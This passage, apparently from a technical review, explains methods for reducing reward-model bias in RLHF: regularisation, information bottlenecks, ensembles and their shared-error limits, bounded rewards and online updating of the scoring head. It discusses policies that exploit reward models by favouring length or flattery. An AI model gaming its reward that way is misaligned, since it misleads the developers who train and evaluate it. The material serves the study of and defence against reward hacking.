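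Hidden-state regularisation aims to preserve the network's general knowledge. The GRM models keep training on text prediction while they learn to score, which discourages the hidden states from specialising too narrowly in the training pairs. In Liu and colleagues' legal benchmark study, the 3-billion-parameter GRM model ranked 88.9% of the off-topic pairs correctly, compared with 66.8% for the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2. But better general features don't help if w still puts weight on the wrong ones. The same GRM model did very badly on stripped caveats, and both GRM models in *BiasReducer* started at about chance on RM-Bench's hard pairs.

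Miao and colleagues introduced information bottlenecks for reward models in 2024. They pass the hidden state through a narrow, noisy layer, which trains the network to discard whatever doesn't help predict raters' choices. This can remove irrelevant details without anyone having to identify them. However, if response length helps predict raters' choices in the training data, the bottleneck will probably keep it.

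*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also tries to reduce bias without labels for it. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the scores of a standard reward model built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma had a 0.488 correlation with length. The paper reports that its own model relied less on length.

### Several reward models instead of one

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one model scores too highly may not get too high a score from the rest. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three methods that Coste and colleagues introduced for combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The last two are forms of pessimism because they lower an answer's combined score when the models' scores differ.

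Suppose three reward models give answer A scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and give answer B scores of 4.5, 1.5 and 1.5. B has the higher average, 2.5 to 2.0, because one model badly overrates it. Ranking the answers by their lowest score instead puts A ahead, 1.9 to 1.5. But if all three models give a 4 to answer C, which is as poor as B, then C beats A and B on both measures.

If the models are different heads on the same hidden state, averaging their scores is the same as using one head whose w is the average of their weight vectors. Taking the lowest score isn't equivalent to using one head, because different heads determine the scores of different answers.

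Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can help. If J models have errors of variance σ² with an average correlation of ρ, the average of their scores has an error variance of

σ² ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J )

If J reward models have independent errors, the variance of their average error is σ²/J, so adding models keeps reducing it. If the errors have pairwise correlation ρ, the variance never falls below ρσ². Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models had about the same error as 1.5 independent ones. This implies ρ ≈ 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 1.8 independent ones. The true equivalent may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors that all the models share.

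They also proved that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. If every model adds 2 points for flattery, the scores are the same as they would be if flattery really were worth 2 points. Disagreement between the models measures only the errors they don't share, so a developer needs outside evidence of quality to find the shared ones.

In the main test, a small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics questions. Combining five reward models picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often, on average, than using a single one (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Picking the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the questions, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average. Only about 3% of the small model's answers were correct, so these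 results may not carry over to stronger policies.

Using more varied reward models in an ensemble should help. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues showing that ensembles do better when their members differ before reward training begins, but that failures common to all members remain. Using reward models built on different base models might reduce the biases each inherits from pretraining, but not those that come from shared preference data.

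### Changing the reward during training

Developers can also bound the reward by passing the score through a function that levels off, such as σ. Raising a score from 1 to 2 then adds 0.15 to the reward, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004, so the policy has less incentive to find answers with very high scores. The ranking doesn't change, however, so best-of-N still picks the same answer. In the earlier flattery example, no score was above 2, and flattering answers would still get the highest reward. As Fein and colleagues point out, such methods can't target and remove a particular bias.

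A fixed reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. Huang and colleagues' method keeps updating the scoring head using the policy's hidden states, and the table compares it with three simpler options. The chat results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, and the summarization results are for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy.

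| Reward model | Win rate, chat (%) | Win rate, summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 30.2 | 75.3 |
| Trained on more preference pairs beforehand, then fixed | 32.2 | 67.3 |
| Head updated during training | 31.8 | 66.9 |
| Head updated, with the policy's hidden states | 38.2 | 81.6 |

Updating w alone helped slightly with chat but lowered the win rate on summaries by more than 8 points. The approach risks such a drop because the reward model learns from its own rankings and not from new human labels. The full method did not lower the win rate in either task, and replacing the policy's hidden states with random noise removed its advantage.

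The reward model's accuracy also rose during training, from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. This is surprising because the model was learning from its own labels, but it can happen if most of those labels are right. The test pairs came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings, and GPT-4 models also judged the chat answers. Both tests therefore measure agreement with GPT-4 and wouldn't reveal a bias that GPT-4 shares with the reward model.

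Huang and colleagues also report that the updated reward model gave the policy's answers higher scores than the fixed one did. This is weak evidence of better quality, because part of their training loss is designed to widen the gaps between scores, and a policy that exploited the reward model would also receive rising scores.
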